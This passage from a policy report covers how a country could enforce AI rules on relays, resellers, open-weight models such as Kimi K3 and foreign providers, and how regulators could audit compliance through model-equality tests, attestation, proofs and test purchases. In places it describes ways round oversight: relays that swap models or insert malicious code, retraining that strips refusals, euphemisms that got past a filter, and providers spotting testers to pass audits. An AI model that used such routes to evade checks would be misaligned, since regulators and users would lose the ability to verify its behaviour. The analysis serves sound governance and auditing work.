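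Models' responses were sometimes less harmful through relays than through the official APIs, and sometimes more harmful. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 under one method of bypassing safeguards through Google's API, and about 0.67 through the relays. Under another method, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI's API and 0.04 through one relay. These results come from three relays in late 2025 and may not hold for the rest of the market.

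Resellers that swap one model for another undermine any safety rule that names a model. Suppose Kenya's health ministry tested GPT-5 and approved it for advising patients, but a clinic's software supplier bought cheap "GPT-5" from a reseller that was serving a different model. Patients would get advice from a model the ministry had never tested, while the clinic believed it was complying. If a patient came to harm, the ministry would investigate the wrong model. A regulator that ran its own tests through a reseller could also approve a model based on another model's results.

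The ministry could require clinics and their suppliers to buy only from the provider or from a distributor that publishes where its access comes from, and to keep the contract and invoices. Honest firms would have little extra to do. They would also avoid the risk of a relay altering the answers it passes on. When a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara tested more than 400 relays, nine inserted malicious code.

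### Identity checks, payments and sellers

Providers can check their customers' identities more carefully. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new account holders for a government document and a live selfie, according to Okta, which sells identity software. Such a check establishes who opened an account, but not who uses it afterwards. In an investigation for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Qian found that a separate business had grown up to get around each control, from location blocks to live identity checks.

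Identity checks still raise a relay's costs, and they raise them more when the provider finds and closes shared accounts quickly. In a hypothetical example, each verified account costs a relay $60 and serves 30 customers. If the account lasts a month, the check adds $2 a month per customer. If the provider closes each account after three days, the relay needs ten accounts a month and the added cost is $20 per customer, which might eliminate the relay's discount.

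Shared accounts are difficult to find because honest gateways look similar. The gateway at Fontys, for example, also put hundreds of people behind the school's own accounts. The provider can tell a school from a relay by checking the account holder's registration, its contract and whom it serves. A provider could also require business customers to pass on each user's country and age group, but not their name. It could then apply national rules to people it cannot identify, as long as the business tells the truth.

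Payment controls can work where relays depend on domestic payment companies. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 percent of 100 surveyed relays accepted cryptocurrency, and that relays also took payment through WeChat and Alipay. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a reason to emphasize cryptocurrency payments, but 60 percent of the relays did not accept them. China could order its payment companies to drop the relays that use them. Some relays would switch to cryptocurrency, and they would probably lose casual customers who did not want the bother.

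Enforcement against domestic sellers affects the same casual customers. Relay sellers have to advertise, so police can find them more easily than they can find a person using a VPN, and prosecuting one seller can frighten many others into closing. Enforcement works less well against sellers abroad and against developers who set up a relay for their own colleagues.

A smaller country would probably have less of a problem with relays than China, because the main American models are sold legally in most of the world and relays there could compete only on price. It could also use its existing regulation of payment companies. A relay selling to students in Nairobi would almost certainly need to accept M-Pesa, Kenya's dominant mobile payment service, and Kenyan regulators oversee the company that runs it.

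## What can still be enforced when a model can be downloaded?

A relay hides the user from the provider, but the provider still runs the model and can close the relay's account. An open-weight model needs no provider once it is downloaded. The student in Nairobi can download a version of Alibaba's Qwen, open it with a free program and type a question that never leaves the laptop, so no outside filter can check it. The program requires no account, so nobody learns the student's age or country. It also works offline, so gateways and network blocks can't stop the student from using it.

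The developer cannot do much to help enforce the rules either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, control who has access or withdraw it. Further training can also remove the refusals the developer built in.

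Copies of a model are hard to recall once they spread. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later, in March 2023, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network with no central server. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the copies stayed in circulation.

### What fits on a laptop

A computer needs to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory required is the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter, and compression can cut this to one byte or half a byte with some loss of quality.

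At half a byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite model at 28 gibibytes (about 30 gigabytes) at one byte per parameter, so half a byte would halve that.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. A large AI processor has 192 gigabytes of memory, so in theory eight should be enough to hold them.

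In practice, Kimi K3's weights do not fit on eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, as Umans, a company that hosts the model, points out in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. Moonshot stores part of the model at higher precision, and the published files take up 1,560 gigabytes, while the eight processors hold 1,536. The computer also needs memory for the conversation. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a popular program for running models, says the easiest option is eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

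| | 30-billion-parameter model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at half a byte per parameter | 15 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Smallest practical machine | Laptop with 32 GB of memory | Server with eight 288 GB processors |
| Download at 100 megabits a second | 20 minutes | About 35 hours |
| Outsiders who may notice the use | None | The hosting company, if the user rents |

A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars, but people can rent one. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 older processors for $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. Four hours would cost $256, which a small, motivated group could easily afford. But the group would need an account and a means of payment, and the cloud company would have a record of both.

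A state can still enforce its rules on most users of the largest open models through the companies that host those models. It can also enforce them on banks and hospitals that have their own servers, because it already supervises these institutions. It has no comparable way to enforce them on a private person with a small model on a laptop.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Four days earlier, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

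One test measured how far models could get towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

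In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the strongest American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

The closed models were tested with their external safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the overall estimate of Kimi K3's ability is based only on the browser test. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

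The two institutes could warn defenders, but neither had the power to delay a Chinese company's release. The results are also dated. In October, *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the American research group Epoch AI, ranked a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, first among open models for hacking. Epoch used the model to turn security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

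### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the measure used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open model's score on a general index and counted the days since a public closed model first reached it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI matched open models with the closed models that performed about as well on its hacking tests.

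| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers train on material resembling the public questions. Raschka's figure also depends on when models are released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. None of these figures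 includes models that companies keep to themselves.

By these estimates, a rule applied by a closed model's provider can cover most people with access to a dangerous ability for roughly three to seven months after the model gains it. Open models that need a data centre then catch up, and the regulator has to apply the rule to the companies that host them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a rule on the provider's service gives the country up to a year to repair software or prepare hospitals, but it does not keep the ability out permanently.

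### Blocking download sites

Most people get open weights from Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models for public download. China blocked the site in 2023, but Chinese developers still get the same files from copies of it hosted elsewhere and from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Chinese companies, including Moonshot, still publish on Hugging Face for users abroad. The block made China's developers more dependent on domestic sites, which the state can supervise, but it did not keep foreign models out.

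Pressure on a site can change what it offers. In May 2025 Civitai, a library of image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people after payment companies objected to some of its content. In July it shut out British visitors because of the Online Safety Act. That month 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but people who wanted to preserve them only had to upload the files elsewhere.

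A state could order every large online model library to stop offering a particular model to visitors from that country. This would work best while few people had copies. But a 15-gigabyte model file fits on a cheap memory stick, so people could still share copies without a website.

### Licences that leave out whole countries

Some developers exclude a territory themselves. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives no rights to individuals who live in the EU or companies based there. The exclusion applies to models that handle images as well as text, which includes every Llama 4 model. People in the EU may still use products that others have built on Llama 4.

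Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator the Chinese company released in December 2024, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea, and forbids using the model's output there. A studio in Brazil could lawfully make an ad with the model but break the licence by showing the ad in Paris.

Neither licence kept the files out of Europe. Meta asks people who download Llama 4 from its Hugging Face page to state their country and accept the terms, but other publishers posted compressed copies without that form. Anyone who found Tencent's page could download its files. Nobody seems to have counted the European users, so it is unclear how widely people there used the models.

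The exclusions matter more to companies, which can be sued and have lawyers who read licences. They can also make a company answerable to the regulator for the model itself. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. A software firm in Lyon that ignored Meta's terms would then have to produce the training documents that the AI Act would otherwise require from Meta, without having the records needed to write them.

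Kimi K3's licence does not exclude any country. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year, but it exempts internal use. The licence also requires users to obey applicable law, so a hosting company that broke Kenyan rules would also breach its licence. But only Moonshot could sue over that breach, and it would have little reason to.

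### Hosting companies and their records

A company that hosts an open model and sells answers from it can do almost everything that a closed provider can. It has user accounts, sees the prompts and answers, and can run a guard model. Retraining removes only the safeguards inside the weights, so a filter on the host's server can stay in place, as Ansari notes. Microsoft and Amazon have hosted DeepSeek models in their clouds since early 2025, and both do substantial business in most of the countries that might want to impose rules on them.

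But a state may have to deal with dozens of such hosts. If one host applied Kenya's rule strictly, its customers could use the same model through another. Umans began serving Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, without any special agreement. Foreign hosts also earn less from each country than the developer of a leading closed model does, so a threat to shut them out is less effective.

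A cloud company that rents out bare machines sees the customer and the bill, but not the questions people ask a model running on them. In 2023 an American executive order called for rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges identity checks feasible within a few years and notes that cloud companies already keep useful billing records. Identity checks and billing records don't cover machines that people own, and a customer refused by one cloud company can split the work among several others.

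These proposals mainly target training, which is far easier to detect than use. Training on 100,000 processors for 90 days uses 216 million processor-hours, while running Kimi K3 for four hours on Hyperstack's 32 processors uses 128. A threshold set to detect training runs would miss that use, and one low enough to catch it would also flag thousands of ordinary customers.

### Bans on DeepSeek's app

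Most official measures against DeepSeek concern its app and website. Italy's January 2025 order doesn't affect a copy of the model running on a server in Milan, because that copy sends no data to DeepSeek. Removing the app from stores doesn't affect such a copy either.

In July 2025 the Czech Republic's cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products, and the government barred public bodies from using them. The warning explicitly exempts DeepSeek's open models if people can inspect the code and the models run locally without contacting the company's servers. Australia's order of February 2025 told federal bodies to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" from their devices. That order may go further, because a weights file could count as a product.

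Microsoft made the same distinction as the Czechs between DeepSeek's app and its model. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app, partly because of where its data went. By then Microsoft had been selling access to a DeepSeek model in its own cloud for more than three months.

Treating a hosted service differently from a local copy makes sense if the worry is that data will reach China. It doesn't prevent dangerous answers, since a local copy gives the same ones. A procurement rule for safety would have to name the model and require tests wherever it runs. It would still cover only what the state buys, and would depend on suppliers disclosing which models their products use. Companies in Russia, for example, have sold models built on Qwen under their own names.

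### Why Washington has not banned Chinese models

The United States has more means of enforcement than any other country but is still unsure how to restrict open models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered limits on government purchases, security warnings and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek would have made it harder to do business with the company but would not have deleted copies of its models already on American computers.

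*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the United States had neither listed the Chinese model makers nor banned their models. American companies had lobbied against restrictions. *Sovereign by necessity* describes a July letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, which accepted stricter rules for government systems that rely on a model run from China but opposed them for copies hosted in the United States.

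In November US officials were considering an easier measure, which would require companies to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The rule would apply to firms such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. A small state could easily copy the rule because enforcing it needs no cooperation from the model's developer. But disclosure works by embarrassing companies, and customers who like the service may not care which model answers them.

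Woodward and Rogoyski compare restrictions on open models to American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s. Those controls failed because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely dropped them by 2000. The comparison is limited because Kimi K3, unlike encryption, can't run on just any computer.

### Chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI processors to China since October 2022. These restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, but they still produced models within months of the leading American ones.

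Few other countries make such chips, but any country can monitor what crosses its borders. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI processors or ship them through its ports. Kenya could keep a register of large AI servers and ask their owners which models they run. The register would work for universities, telecoms companies and cloud firms, which buy their servers openly. It would miss laptops and gaming computers. Burdensome registration would also push firms to rent servers abroad.

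A register also shows only where the hardware is. Chips that count and report their own computations might reveal more, but Ansari rates them as needing further research and cites one estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough were in use. Even a perfect counter would measure only the amount of computing, so it could not distinguish a homework question from a request for malware.

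### Should the duty fall on developers or deployers?

Open weights strengthen Hacker and colleagues' case for regulating local deployers in one respect. A bank that downloads the weights can retrain the model, keep full logs and refuse an update until it has run its own tests. The bank, the server and the records are within the regulator's jurisdiction, and the bank cannot blame a foreign company for sudden changes to the model.

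A safety rule that applies only to deployers can make a product less safe. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, explains why, drawing on a game-theoretic study that its writer coauthored with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. The study models a developer and a deployer who each choose how much to spend on safety. Suppose, in invented numbers, that the developer would contribute six points of safety and the deployer four, for a total of ten. If a law requires the deployer to make sure the finished product scores at least nine, the developer can cut its contribution to two, knowing that the deployer must add the other seven. The product then scores nine, one point lower than it would without the law.

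The study found that well-chosen requirements on both companies can avoid this, because each can invest knowing that the other has to do its part. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from actual laws. It also assumes a regulator that can bind both companies, and Kenya could not bind Moonshot. The backfire effect may be weak there, because a developer that gives its weights away worldwide is unlikely to pay much attention to what Kenyan banks must do. But the banks would still inherit whatever level of safety the developer chose.

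The case for regulating developers is strongest where no deployer exists. Only the developer can decide what goes into the training data, which tests to run before release and whether to publish at all. In 2025 researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI gave a model a protection that deployers cannot add later, by leaving texts on dangerous biology out of its training data. The model withstood much longer attempts to teach it the missing knowledge than models with ordinary safeguards did, but it could still use such information if a user supplied it.

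Duties on developers become much less effective once a model's weights are public. If Moonshot withdrew Kimi K3 from Europe at the European Commission's request, its own service would end there, but downloaded copies would keep working. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the AI Act and its code of practice cover such models, including for people who modify them. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model the size of Kimi K3, almost nobody outside a large company could reach that level.

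A state can use criminal law against a person who has a model on a laptop. In February 2025 Britain announced that it would make possessing AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. A state can enforce this kind of law without help from a provider, a host or another government. But police would usually find the file only after seizing the computer for some other reason.

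## How would a regulator know that the rule is being followed?

A regulator can test a model that a company runs as a service, though nobody can check what a student does with a model on a laptop. Suppose Kenya allows a foreign chatbot on two conditions: the provider must run the version that Kenya's regulator tested, and the provider must filter out requests for sexual images of real people. The regulator then has to find out whether the provider is running that version, whether the filter is switched on for users in Kenya, and whether the filter works.

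### Comparing the service with a reference copy

A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor therefore can't rely on one odd answer and has to compare many answers from the service with many from a copy of the model known to be genuine.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and scores each pair of answers to a prompt by how often the same character appears in the same position. The distance between the two sources is:

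distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If one model wrote both groups, the distance should be close to zero. For example, if answers match at 12 percent of positions within each group but only 9 percent between the groups, the distance is 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.18 = 0.06. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance at least that large, the two sources probably differ.

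With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77 percent of trials. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some versions of Meta's Llama. In summer 2024 the team tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. A mismatch does not prove that a company swapped the model, because compression or different settings can also cause one. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

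A company can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by running the advertised model on each answer and measuring how unlikely the words are under that model. It adjusts for the service's general level of randomness and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. When a company swapped 10 percent of answers, a test of 200 requests caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent at each of 26 honest services. An adapted version of the 2024 test caught none of the 10 percent swaps it was tried on.

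The newer test almost never detected a swap to the previous release of the same model when it was served from the developer's own platform with long answers. A safety regulator might care most about this swap, since an older release may lack a newer safeguard. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, the test also flagged a service that openly adds its own instructions to requests. A provider that obeyed Kenya's rule by giving the model an extra instruction could therefore look as if it had swapped the model, unless the regulator added the same instruction to its reference copy.

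A regulator can run its own reference copy of an open model such as Qwen, but for closed models such as GPT and Claude, the reference answers have to come from the provider's official service. Comparing a reseller's answers with these is enough to catch dishonest resellers. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing relays, detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. The comparison does not catch a provider that changes the official service. The regulator could save answers from the day of approval and compare later ones with them, but it would learn only that something had changed.

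### Certificates and proofs

Some chips can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a certificate of exactly which code is running. This is called attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that an auditor can compare the certificate with published fingerprints of the code, and can use public logs of old certificates to check later what ran on a given day.

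A per-answer certificate would go further and tie one answer to its prompt, the model's weights and the protected machine. A zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, called a commitment, and then proves, without revealing the weights, that this model produced a given answer.

Ansari rates all three as not yet ready, using company documents from May 2026:

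| Method | Rating | Why API customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term | Cloud companies have the protected hardware, but the big providers have not built it into their model APIs |
| Per-answer certificate | Requires R&D | No company sells one; existing signatures cover only the model's intermediate reasoning |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Requires R&D | Proofs for leading models take far too much computing |

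Attestation has advanced since then. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added protected hardware to one of its products in September and plans to publish the software so that auditors can check that it does not store or leak data (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). OpenAI began a pilot of private inference with a small group of business customers in November (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

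These products are designed to hide customers' text from the provider. If the provider cannot read the question, its safety filter has to run inside the protected machine. The certificate could then cover the filter too, but the regulator would also have to check that the settings switch it on for Kenya.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, and it ties the provider to particular chips. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), attestation does not extend to the AI processors that Google and Amazon design themselves.

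Proofs require much more computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. FlashProve also handles only about 1,000 tokens of text at a time, according to *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system.

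A regulator could reduce the extra computing by asking for proofs of only a few answers. If it picked one answer in a thousand, the proofs would add about 7 to 10 percent to the computing needed. It would have to pick the answers after users had received them, because otherwise the provider could run the approved model only for those answers.

Song's own system saves computing by checking only random parts of each calculation. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computing and still pass. The system also leaves out separate classifiers, so a valid proof would not show whether a guard model had checked the answer.

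### Test purchases

A regulator can check the filter by acting as an ordinary customer, as inspectors do when they send a teenager to buy cigarettes. Kenya's regulator could give a hundred people phones on different networks and have them open free and paid accounts.

The testers would start with blatant requests that even a weak filter should catch. If the service grants most of them, the filter is probably off for Kenya. They would then reword the requests, use Swahili or Nairobi slang, and try euphemisms like those that got past Grok. If the service blocks the blatant requests but grants these, that suggests the filter is on but weak. The testers would need to repeat this on every app, website and button that reaches the model. They would also need to send harmless requests to count wrong refusals.

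Testing whether an AI model follows a safety rule can itself be a crime. In November 2025 Britain announced that it would let authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse, because this testing would otherwise be illegal. A country that wants to enforce this kind of rule needs a similar exemption.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the testers send 299 forbidden requests and the service refuses them all. If the filter really failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of this result would be

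0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

or just under 5 percent. The regulator can therefore say, at 95 percent confidence, that the filter fails on fewer than 1 percent of such requests. With 298 prompts the chance would be slightly above 5 percent.

| Forbidden prompts, all refused | Failure rate that the result rules out |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5 percent or more |
| 299 | 1 percent or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1 percent or more |
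| 29,956 | 0.01 percent or more |

A regulator that wants to allow one failure and still support the 1 percent claim needs 473 prompts. It has to set both numbers before testing, because adding prompts after a bad result until the result improves makes the stated confidence false.

The calculation assumes that the testers draw the prompts at random from the requests the rule covers, and that each prompt is a separate trial. If they send 299 versions of one sentence, they learn little more than whether the filter recognises that sentence.

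The test accounts must also get the same treatment as other accounts. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and cut emissions while it lasted. An AI provider could recognise testers from a government network address, a batch of new accounts paid for with one card, or 299 forbidden requests in an afternoon. Even a provider that isn't trying to cheat may treat testers differently, since many services become stricter with accounts that keep breaking the rules. A hundred people who each send three prompts over several weeks, from their own neighbourhoods, would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary users.

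The prompts also have to resemble real use, which is the weakest assumption because only the provider sees what Kenyans ask. The regulator could request a sample of refused questions, but that would leave out every question the filter missed, so the regulator should add examples from complaints and police cases.

A filter can do well on a test and still fail against people who keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.5 percent chance of success, the filter would meet the 1 percent standard, but someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

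### When the model changes every few weeks

A test result applies only to the version tested. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). At that pace, more than nine in ten services would change within a year. The sample consisted of cheap services, so leading chatbots may change at a different rate. In one case, Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one and recorded this in its public list of changes.

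Providers can miss changes too. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that degraded some of Claude's answers. These went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

One auditing method looks for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the model shifts those odds enough for the auditor to detect it from a few very short answers. Hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents a year per service. The method found no suitable prompts for about a fifth of the services tried, and it would probably miss a change to a separate guard model, because the harmless prompts it uses would get the same answers as before. The regulator would therefore also need a rule that providers report changes to their filters.

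If a provider updates its model every four weeks, testing each update with 299 prompts takes 3,887 prompts a year. The testers would have to keep writing new ones, because the provider can read every prompt they send and could train its filter on them.

Frequent testing can also penalise good providers. A filter that fails on 0.1 percent of requests, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, would still have about a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in each round and a 98 percent chance over the year. If any failure led to a fine, almost every provider would eventually pay one. It would be fairer to let a failure trigger a larger test.

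### Looking inside the company

| Method | What a regulator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rights | The filter's settings for the country and the fingerprint of the weights in use | Inspectors need the company's consent, and often its government's, if the servers are abroad |
| Access to logs | How many local requests went through the filter | The company writes the logs and may delete them |
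| Local representative | The company's documents and explanations | The representative usually cannot see the company's systems |
| Independent auditor | Much of what an inspector would see | The company usually chooses and pays the auditor |

Logs can cover millions of real requests, far more than test purchases can. But Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90, and that OpenAI lets approved customers opt out of storage. An inspector who arrived six months after a complaint might find nothing, so the rule would have to set how long providers must keep records.

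The regulator can use test purchases to check the logs. Its testers note the exact time of each request, and the regulator later asks the company for the matching entries. If the testers make 59 requests at random times and the company can produce every matching entry, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of such requests are missing from the logs.

An independent auditor can see trade secrets that a company would not show to a foreign government, and several countries can rely on the same audit report. Companies already pay for some audits. Ansari lists Anthropic's certificates for information security and AI management, but these cover how the company manages risks, not how often users in Nairobi get past a filter.

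### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has already tried long-term inspection of a foreign company's technology. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the equipment Huawei sold to British networks. A company in Huawei's group owned the centre, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). An oversight board led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supervised the work and published its findings each year.

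The inspectors found serious faults. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2019 the board traced them to poor engineering and said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Two years later the quality of Huawei's software had still not improved overall, according to Total Telecom. The centre could find and report faults but could not make Huawei fix them.

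The centre that inspected Huawei's source code also struggled with a question an AI regulator would face: whether the product in use was the one inspectors had examined. The inspectors had the source code, but the networks ran finished software built from it. Capacity Media quotes the authorities as wanting the centre to show routinely that the two matched. The 2021 report recorded progress on this, more than ten years after the centre opened.

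Matching would be simpler for an AI model, because inspectors can compute a fingerprint of the weights in seconds or minutes and compare it with the approved one. Examining the model would be harder. An engineer can find a fault by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights and predict which requests the model will refuse, so inspectors would have to test its behaviour after every update. They would also need access to servers abroad, whereas Huawei's equipment was in Britain.

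The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020) notes that the board had no direct role in Huawei's wider strategy or its interests outside Britain. In July 2020 Britain ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from important chip technology, and British officials no longer believed they could vouch for its future products.

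Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments could review its source code, but the United States banned sales of its software in 2024. An AI provider has little reason to pay for inspections if passing them does not protect its access to the market. A regulator could encourage cooperation by promising that a product that passes can stay on sale for a fixed period unless new evidence of harm appears.
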